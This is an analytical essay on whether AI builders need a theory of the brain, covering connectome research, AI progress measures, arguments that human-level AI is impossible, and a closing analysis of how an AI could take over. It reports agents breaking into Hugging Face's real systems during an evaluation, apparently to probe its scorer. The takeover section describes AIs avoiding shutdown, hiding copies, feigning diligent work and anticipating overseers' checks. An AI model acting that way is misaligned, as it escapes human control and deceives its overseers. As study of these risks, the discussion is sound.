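Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods lead to a correct understanding of the brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied these methods to something engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had already photographed the chip and traced its wiring, which gave Jonas and Kording a perfect map of 3,510 transistors and a simulation that showed the state of each one at every moment. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as examples of the chip's behaviour.

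Neuroscientists often study a brain region by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same to the transistors, disabling one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. These transistors actually belonged to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers. The wiring map was misleading too, because software sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.

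Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real patterns but didn't lead to anything like the explanation an engineering student learns. This supports Allen and Greaves, because it suggests that collecting more data about the brain won't by itself produce an understanding of it. The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, since it has far fewer parts and no randomness. But the experiment was unfair to neuroscience in one respect. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one function, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their results might have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

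The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* offers a similar test in a living animal. The worm has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the map included roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which join cells electrically. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explained 25 years later that the map also had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord.

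Scientists have worked out some of the worm's circuits, including the one that makes it back away from a touch. But the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concludes that the wiring can't predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. For the *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers activated neurons and recorded how others responded. The signals differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to cells the neurons aren't directly connected to.

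Other researchers have since drafted a map of this "wireless" signalling. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes a dense network, some of whose main hubs are neurons that hardly anyone had studied. Scientists finished one map and found they needed another, which is a very small-scale example of the complexity brake. Four decades after White's map, they still can't fully explain an animal with 302 neurons.

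### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would try to avoid this problem by scanning a brain in detail and building a software copy that works the same way. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can simulate systems they don't understand, and that brain scanners were improving exponentially. The microprocessor example partly supports his argument. Its simulation ran the games perfectly from a wiring map, and would have done so even if nobody involved had known what an adding circuit was.

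But whoever wrote that simulation had to know how a transistor responds to its inputs. Allen and Greaves objected to copying because a scan doesn't supply the equivalent knowledge about a brain's parts. So Cannon is right that emulation doesn't require a theory of how the brain thinks, but it does require a good account of what each kind of neuron and synapse does.

A connectome is a complete wiring map of a nervous system. The largest maps cover very different fractions of the brains they come from.

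| Animal | Approximate number of neurons | Extent of the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, with over 50 million synapses (2024) |
| Mouse | 70 million in the brain | About a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with over 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses (2025) |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses (2024) |

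In late 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord. The mouse map is especially useful because the researchers also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so others can compare wiring with function. But a whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the piece they mapped. The images of the human sample took up 1.4 petabytes. Images of a whole human brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up some 1.7 million petabytes at the same resolution.

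These maps also leave out much of what an emulation would need. Among the missing details, Jonas and Kording list the chemical each neuron uses to signal, the types of channel in its membrane, and how the current through each synapse varies with voltage. Suppose neurons A and B each have ten synapses onto neuron C. If both excite C, it fires when they do, but if B inhibits C, the two inputs may cancel out and C stays silent. A map that shows only connections looks the same in both cases. The map also comes from a dead brain, so it doesn't show how the connections would have changed as the animal learned.

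Researchers can fill some of the gaps by inference. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated almost the whole fly brain, using one simple rule for every neuron and predictions of which signalling chemical each one uses. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding. The result is impressive for such a crude model, but feeding on contact with sugar is close to a reflex, and the simulated fly can't learn. Computing power isn't the obstacle for a brain this size. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the fly's connectome on Intel's brain-inspired chips.

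Allen and Greaves's pessimism about copying the brain has held up well so far. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and no emulation of even the worm appears to reproduce its full range of behaviour.

### Building from scratch

Their argument holds only if all the alternatives are slow, though, and progress in building AI from scratch has been fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a roughly sixtyfold rise in under two and a half years. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, where 16 hours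 is the most its tasks can reliably measure.

METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a sixtyfold rise. A more serious limitation is that most of METR's tasks involve software and have easily scored results. A model that succeeds at day-long programming tasks half the time might still be very bad at running a restaurant. These figures don't show that AI has reached human level or that it will.

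They do undermine a premise that AI Impacts includes in its reconstruction of the argument, that AI research wasn't improving exponentially. On this measure it has improved exponentially, and no breakthrough in understanding the brain came first. Allen and Greaves were disputing a prediction about 2045, so their conclusion could still be correct, but one of their main reasons for it now looks weak.

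Even so, a complexity brake may be operating in AI. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept spending more on research. Such a brake makes progress more expensive, and stops it only when people are no longer willing or able to fund the research.

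### Models that their developers can't explain

AI developers work without a theory of the brain, and they don't have a theory of their own models either. They know a network's layout, the procedure that trained it and the value of every weight, but they can't fully explain how the weights produce a particular answer. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes leading researchers who admit this. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2019 that nobody really knows how the networks work, and Yoshua Bengio said in 2024 that he doubted anyone ever would.

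The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares this to the steam engine, which people used before they understood it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the work that began thermodynamics until 1824. A supporter of Allen and Greaves could reply that thermodynamics later helped engineers design much better engines, so a theory might still be needed for the final steps to human-level AI. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than saying engineers can't get there without one.

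In October 2026 a dispute broke out over how mysterious the models are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that artificial neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in a 2014 image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped to make it famous, but he now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. From preliminary checks of a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function.

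In a 2023 project, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL itself, though his criteria have also changed.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting models at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He worries that neurons that make sense individually could do something different in combination. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and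 his technical paper on language models has not yet appeared.

The dispute between Hilton and Cammarata hardly affects Allen and Greaves's argument. If Hilton is right, developers have built very capable systems that they barely understand, and even if Cammarata is right, the explanation of the 2014 network came 12 years after the network. The dispute matters much more for control, because overseers who can't interpret a model's internal activity have to judge it mostly by its behaviour.

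### What evolution managed without a theory

Human intelligence came from natural selection, a process that involves no understanding. For hundreds of millions of years, genes that built slightly more useful brains left more copies of themselves. A theory of the brain therefore can't be strictly necessary for making one. Training a neural network also relies on a long series of small changes, but backpropagation directs them, whereas mutations are random.

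It is less clear how much this should encourage engineers. Evolution involved an astronomical number of animals, more than any company could simulate. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that there is also a selection effect. If intelligence had evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded, so they could infer almost nothing from their own existence about how likely intelligence was to evolve.

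Octopuses show that considerable intelligence has evolved more than once on Earth, although the human level apparently hasn't. They can open jars and find their way through mazes, but their last common ancestor with people lived over 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Evolution worked with living cells, however, so its success doesn't answer Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue on mathematical grounds that no computer could match a human mind.

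### An ability that may still be missing

A narrower version of Allen and Greaves's argument survives. Current methods may lack some ability that takeover requires, and engineers may be unable to supply it until they learn how the brain does it. Zador and colleagues' list of gaps contains some candidates, such as the ability to keep learning after release. This version holds only if more data and computing power, and the ordinary trial and error that produced the transformer, would all fail to produce the missing ability.

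Good evidence for this claim would start with an ability that barely improved over several generations of models while spending and other scores kept rising. Someone would then have to show that a mechanism borrowed from the brain closed the gap when rival methods with the same data and computing power didn't. ARC Prize's experiments on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model were this kind of test, and the brain-inspired hierarchy added very little. People who make the claim should also name the missing ability in advance. Otherwise, they can switch to another one whenever engineers solve a problem without neuroscience.

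If ordinary engineering produced an ability that had seemed to require understanding the brain, that would be evidence against the claim that AI's builders must understand it first. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game looked like such an ability when ARC-AGI-3 came out, but within six months GPT-6 Astra had closed much of the gap with people. Skilled physical work in unfamiliar places is a better candidate now, because progress there has been much slower.

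Even if AI's builders must understand the brain first, the wait may not be long. The complexity brake slows the search for a full explanation of the brain, but a single missing ability might depend on a single finding. Fukushima built a network based on Hubel and Wiesel's description of simple and complex cells in the cat's visual system, even though they were far from explaining that system. The next such finding could take decades, or it could already be published but unread by engineers.

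### Whether AI is speeding up brain science

How long any wait lasts also depends on how fast neuroscience moves, and AI has clearly sped up parts of it. White's team traced the worm's 302 neurons by hand. The fly's brain has over 400 times as many, but software traced a first draft of the map, which people then corrected in about 33 person-years. AI can also predict what neurons will do. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on the activity of mouse neurons while the mice watched videos, and it then predicted the neurons' responses to kinds of image it hadn't been trained on. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on a model like this and test only the most interesting results on real mice.

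So far the acceleration is mostly in describing and predicting the brain, and it is less clear that explanations are coming any faster. Researchers who reconstructed a tiny piece of mouse cortex wrote in 2015 that a more complete description doesn't necessarily make a system easier to understand (quoted in Freethought Blogs, *Reconstructing a brain*, 2015). A network that predicts the activity of a mouse's visual cortex may leave neuroscientists with two systems they can't explain, although the artificial one is much easier to experiment on.

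More capable AI might eventually work out the explanations as well. But an AI that could do most of neuroscience by itself would already be extremely capable, and its builders would have made it without the theory that Allen and Greaves thought was necessary.

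## Arguments that human-level AI is mathematically out of reach

Allen and Greaves thought human-level AI was a long way off, a claim that measurements of progress can support or weaken. Two newer arguments, if correct, would settle the matter without measurements. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue that no computer could ever match human intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that a computer could do so in principle, but say they have proved that nobody can build one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

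### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They count an AI as AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
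2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say it would remain impossible even with faster computers and bigger memories. They think no machine will match even a crow's general intelligence, let alone a human's.

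"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. Weather is one of his examples, and a hurricane can illustrate all seven.

| Feature | Meaning | In a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Parts come and go, and so do kinds of interaction | The storm forms an eye, then breaks up over land |
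| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact differently | Vapour, droplets and ice each exchange heat in their own way |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity pulls raindrops down while electrical forces hold them together |
| Non-ergodic behaviour | Averages don't reveal the system's course | The average track of past storms doesn't show where this one will land |
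| Drivenness | A supply of energy stops the system settling down | Warm seawater keeps feeding the storm |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting | Outside air becomes part of the storm and later leaves it |
| Chaos | Tiny differences grow into large ones | A slight error in today's wind readings can ruin next week's forecast |

Chaos is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Under the rule x<sub>new</sub> = 4x(1 − x), a sequence that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84, 0.5376, and then 0.9943. A sequence that starts at 0.3001 stays close to the first initially, but at the twelfth step the first has reached 0.55 and the second 0.15. Someone who measured the starting point to within a ten-thousandth would have little idea where the sequence was twelve steps later.

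Landgrebe and Smith's case rests on seven features of complex systems taken together. One is that the system itself changes. A brain's connections change as it learns, so a model fitted to last year's brain describes a system that no longer exists. More data about the past doesn't remove the problem if the system keeps changing.

Landgrebe and Smith extend the argument to language and social life. What a person means by "it's cold in here" depends on who else is in the room, whether the window is open, and what the speaker wants. People understand such remarks because they share much background knowledge and have intentions of their own. A neural network has to learn from examples, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no collection of past conversations can be representative of future ones. They treat social and moral norms similarly. They also consider mastery of language necessary for AGI,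 so failure at conversation would rule AGI out.

Their argument about machine rule concerns the singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Kurzweil predicted. To start it, an AI would have to design a machine more intelligent than itself. At least in the early stages it would need people's help, so it would have to communicate persuasively while pursuing a series of very complicated goals. Only an AGI could do that, they argue, so if AGI is impossible, the singularity is too.

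### Impossible, or only beyond current methods

Computer science does contain proofs of impossibility. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a program, H, that always gave the right answer. They could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H predicts that D will run forever and runs forever if H predicts that D will stop. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

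In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no mathematical proof that human-level AI is impossible. They examine known ways of modelling complex systems and argue that each one fails, which shows at most that current mathematics can't model these systems adequately. They reply that the mathematics needed would be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never happen. Rapaport regards this as an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, though their descendants invented it.

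He seems right about the logic, but a weaker argument survives the objection. If the brain defies every known method, one might reasonably expect that no one will emulate it soon. That is only a forecast, though, and must be weighed against other evidence about AI progress.

Rapaport also asks why a model would have to be so accurate. In a passage about self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith call for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall. People constantly act on incomplete knowledge, and an AI that did so no worse than they do would meet half of the book's definition of AGI.

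Simon makes a similar point about coping with the world. The best tools people have for coping with a hurricane are computer models, which don't predict it exactly. So either people don't really cope with complex systems, in which case an AI needn't do so to match them, or imperfect models are good enough.

He then distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same type, which is easier. Scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though predicting where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore is extremely hard. Similarly, predicting the twelfth number in one of the sequences above requires knowing the starting value very precisely, but almost any starting value will produce another sequence of the same kind. A person who wants to live forever as software may need an exact copy of their own brain, but a company that wants an AGI needs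 only a system with human-level intelligence.

Simon also questions two other steps. Scientists disagree about how much chaos a healthy brain contains, so it may lack one of the seven features. Digital systems may also have many of these features. For instance, a network's weights keep changing during training, and a small difference can lead to a different final state. Even if intelligence depends on complexity, it isn't obvious that computers must lack it.

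### Matching the brain without modelling it

The argument depends as much on its first premise, that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI, as on its mathematics. Without that premise, AGI could be possible even if the brain is impossible to model. Chess programs beat world champions without simulating a champion's neurons, and aeroplanes fly without feathers, a comparison that Rapaport borrows from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin.

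Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the chess example. They call DeepMind's success at Go a stunning achievement, but point out that a board game has fixed rules and a small, closed world, unlike a conversation or a business negotiation. This is a fair reason not to generalise from games, but it doesn't show that handling a conversation requires modelling a brain. The claim that an AI must predict the messy world accurately also faces the earlier objection that people can't do so either.

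Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the first edition of their book came out. By July 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, although he denied that it understood what it was saying and expected Landgrebe and Smith to deny this too.

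A defender of the book can therefore say that language models imitate conversation without mastering it, and can point to their mistakes. But this defence makes the argument much less reassuring. If a machine can sustain most conversations without a mathematical model of the brain, its makers have avoided the obstacle, at least for that task. The machine's lack of understanding would then describe how it works, and people could still find its replies useful or persuasive.

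### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program exists that behaves as people do. They ask how hard it would be to find such a program by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. To make the problem precise, they write both as strings of binary digits, with n digits for the situation. A rule called a distribution, D, determines how often each pair turns up. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

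Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is in B<sub>s</sub>. The fraction on the right is the probability that a guess would be, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat a guess. If people might show two of ten possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n, the program has to succeed only 21% of the time.

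That is a very low standard for human-likeness, and van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier in other ways. They assume the data contain no errors or bias. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and it may fail on most attempts as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. They reason that if the task is infeasible even under these conditions, it must be infeasible for real engineers, who have messy data scraped from the internet.

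Their theorem states that the task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer. Methods for intractable problems typically need something closer to 2<sup>n</sup> steps. For the same n, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. An intractable problem can therefore be solvable in principle, and even easy for small n, but impractical to solve at a realistic size.

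More exactly, they show that the task is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof relies on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and it is guaranteed that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which. Although the two cases are very different, a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling them apart is intractable.

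Now suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method labelled examples in place of human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the process several times.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

This would be an efficient solution to a problem that has none. It follows that Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

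Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual use but will behave very differently under rigorous testing. They also think that dividing the mind into separate abilities won't help, because anyone who could learn the parts and efficiently put them together would have solved the whole problem.

### Data that need not come from people

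The weakness is in the first step of that procedure. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it labelled strings that may have nothing to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that D has two meanings. In the informal account it is the distribution of human behaviour, while in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that no efficient method can learn human behaviour.

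To illustrate the problem with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", the photograph collection used in the 2012 image-recognition contest. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network learned to do it. The argument would even apply to sorting pictures into bright and dark ones, which is easy.

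Real data have structure that makes learning easier, and a learner can have a built-in tendency to exploit it, called an inductive bias, as convolutional networks do with images. The hardest distributions to learn have no structure that a learner could use. For example, a computer can generate labels with a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards, but people don't make everyday decisions that way.

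The proof considers only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently, and Guerzhoy says van Rooij and her colleagues treat this restriction as significant. He answers that it still allows data no human would produce, such as strings that break every rule of grammar.

Guerzhoy also considers a more promising way to repair the proof. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as anything a computer does. But the task may become much easier if the training data include the person's written working. If the data leave it out, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting coded messages without the key. Anyone repairing the proof would have to show that the hard cases are a natural and important part of human behaviour.

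His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people, but he doesn't claim that human-like AI is feasible. Human behaviour could still be intractable to learn, but proving that would require a precise mathematical description of how people behave, and cognitive science is a long way from having one.

Language models provide some evidence in the other direction. Text is a record of human behaviour, and a model typically chooses the next fragment from tens of thousands of possibilities. Even if a person might naturally write any of a hundred of them, a random guess would rarely find one, while current models usually do. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, and text is only part of what people do. But van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems fail even their low standard, which is very hard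 to believe for text.

Children are a second awkward case for the proof because they come to behave like people within a few years, after seeing only a limited sample of human behaviour. The best reply is that evolution gives them a head start. That may be correct, but it implies that human behaviour is learnable with the right inductive bias. The proof doesn't establish whether engineers can find a good enough one.

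### Takeover by an AI that isn't human-like

Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would limit how well AI can imitate people, not how capable it can be. A program succeeds in Dr Ingenia's task only by doing what a person might do, so a Go program that won with a move no human would consider would fail. The vision networks that Linsley and colleagues studied became less like people as their accuracy approached and sometimes passed the human level, although van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" AI as if the two went together.

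Someone could try to close this gap by replacing "behaviours people show" with "behaviours that achieve a goal". The proof would work just as well, but Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because the real world is no more arbitrary than human behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out more. If they are right, no machine will ever cope with the human world as well as people do, however alien its workings, because their definition of AGI includes all such machines. To rule out takeover, they would also have to show that nothing less than an AGI could take over, but their argument about persuasion and complicated goals covers only a runaway singularity. Rapaport remarks that an AI that couldn't understand a pun might still rule the world. A system could be hopeless at jokes and child care but very good at breaking into computers. People could also lose control gradually by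 handing over decisions to systems that aren't especially intelligent.

The book quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who considers robot overlords a distraction from the problem of software that isn't smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on human institutions. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that a machine could "will" a takeover, but a system can have dangerous motives without having a will in their sense.

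## What an AI would need to know about people to take over

Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine rule relies partly on the claim that an AI would need to talk people into helping it. Other writers have described takeovers that involve much less talking, or none. Critics of these scenarios answer that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power over people. Takeover consists of several steps, and an AI might have to know a great deal about people for one step and nothing for another, though both sides tend to discuss it as a single event.

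### The steps and the knowledge each needs

To take over, an AI would have to gain resources, such as money and computing power, avoid being shut down, and either secure people's cooperation or no longer need it. It would then have to keep control. These steps could overlap, and in a gradual takeover nobody, including the AI, would need to plan them.

An AI's knowledge of how people think and behave could be at one of four levels:

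- **None.** The AI gets what it wants without predicting anyone.
- **Statistical regularities.** It knows what people tend to do, as an insurer knows that young drivers have more crashes without knowing which ones will.
- **A model of particular people.** It can predict what a certain engineer or minister will do, as an old friend or a skilled blackmailer might.
- **A theory of how the brain works.** It can explain how neurons produce the behaviour.

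The table shows the least knowledge that could be enough for each step. The ratings are the author's own, since none of the writers on takeover grades the steps this way.

| Step | Least knowledge that could be enough | When the AI would need more |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | None, if it gets computing power through technical skill | Regularities, if it earns money from customers or markets |
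| Avoiding shutdown | None, if copies run where nobody looks or people don't want to switch it off | Regularities in what overseers check, or a model of a particular overseer who is suspicious |
| Securing cooperation | Regularities, if any of a large number of people will do | A model of particular people, if it needs a certain general or chief executive |
| Removing the need for cooperation | None, if machines can do the work | Regularities, if people can fight back |
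| Holding control | None, if people can't resist or have stopped trying | Regularities or models of particular people, if it rules through them |

No step requires a theory of the brain, though one might help, for instance by revealing weaknesses in human judgement that don't show up in ordinary behaviour. A step that requires no knowledge of people may still be hard, because it may demand technical or physical skills that AI doesn't have.

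### Gaining resources

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and making money. Only manipulation is directly about people, although planning and making money also involve predicting them. Bostrom argued that an AI good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five.

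Davis (2014) argues in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, that a large gain in intelligence needn't bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous physical power. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects an advanced AI to be to people as people are to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains but mice manage perfectly well in a world with them.

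The example of the elephant shows that intelligence doesn't bring power unless an animal can turn it into tools or organisation. This is less reassuring about AI, because developers train it specifically to write software and do research. Bostrom's list also names particular abilities, so his argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, adds that an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though they can't do many things.

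Davis also argues that running a mind faster only saves time, since a slower one could do the same things eventually. MIRI thinks that saving time is the danger. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could fit about 115 years of thinking into an hour. But MIRI accepts that speed would help much less if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, which takes years to build. People would slow the AI down in the same way, because it would still have to wait for a customer to answer an email.

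In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a foundation that funds work on AI risk, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations to train, and needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The operations used in training would be enough to run the AI for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, so the company that trained it could use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the company could still run 30 million of them, which would be a very large workforce.

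Karnofsky compares these copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. They would need to know only a little about humans to make money. Trading firms already profit from patterns in prices without knowing why any particular person bought or sold.

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski doubts that a brilliant mind could achieve so much by itself. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he argues that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor, but they can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were on a desert island, he says, it would be centuries before they could start making chips. He is right that an AI would depend on factories and power stations that millions of people keep running. But an AI with an internet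 connection can use what civilisation has already built for as long as people maintain it. His argument therefore casts more doubt on whether an AI could do without people than on whether it could gain resources.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation used technical skill to break into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in shows that AI can get access nobody intended it to have without first winning people over. It doesn't show that AI can gather enough resources to take over, or that these agents wanted to. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

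### Avoiding shutdown

Davis thinks engineers could easily build an off switch that a machine can't block. They could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a certain signal. The robot couldn't prevent this and probably couldn't find out how the device worked. Davis would also leave the power grid and nuclear weapons under the control of conventional programs whose behaviour people understand.

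These precautions are sensible, and the switch might be enough for a robot in a warehouse. But cutting the power in one building doesn't stop copies of a program running elsewhere. Davis acknowledges that a foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligent AI that controls its own off switch.

An off switch is also useful only if someone decides to press it. OpenAI says that about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, it worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In other cases, people may know that a system is misbehaving but be unwilling to stop it. Suppose a hospital uses one AI to manage its appointments, prescriptions and staff rotas. Turning it off on a busy morning could harm patients, so the managers hesitate. The AI benefits from this delay even if it didn't predict that they would hesitate.

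Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe from shutdown. In one of his scenarios, human allies buy property and rent servers for the AIs, so everything officially belongs to people. In another, the AIs stay on a company's servers and pretend to do their jobs. To pass for a normal customer or a diligent worker, an AI has to know the statistical patterns of normal activity. An overseer who already suspects something is much harder to fool, and the AI may need to predict what that particular person will check next.

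People might notice warning signs and act in time. Karnofsky expects some warnings but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly go from obeying to fighting once they see that they could win together. He also doubts that a balance of power between AIs owned by different companies would protect anyone if the AIs sided with one another. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AIs that want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. This is a big assumption, because human conspiracies often collapse when one member informs on the others, and some of the AIs might do the same.

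### Securing people's cooperation

In Ceglowski's best-known argument, Stephen Hawking wants to put his cat into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if the cat refuses, his far greater intelligence doesn't help. Ceglowski anticipates the objection that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair, and replies that a new AI would also have no body and would have to achieve its goals by talking.

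He then considers stronger opponents. Albert Einstein could at least grab his cat, but he would be relying on brute force, and the cat might do quite well. Even organised groups with modern weapons can fail. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging crops, and most of the emus escaped.

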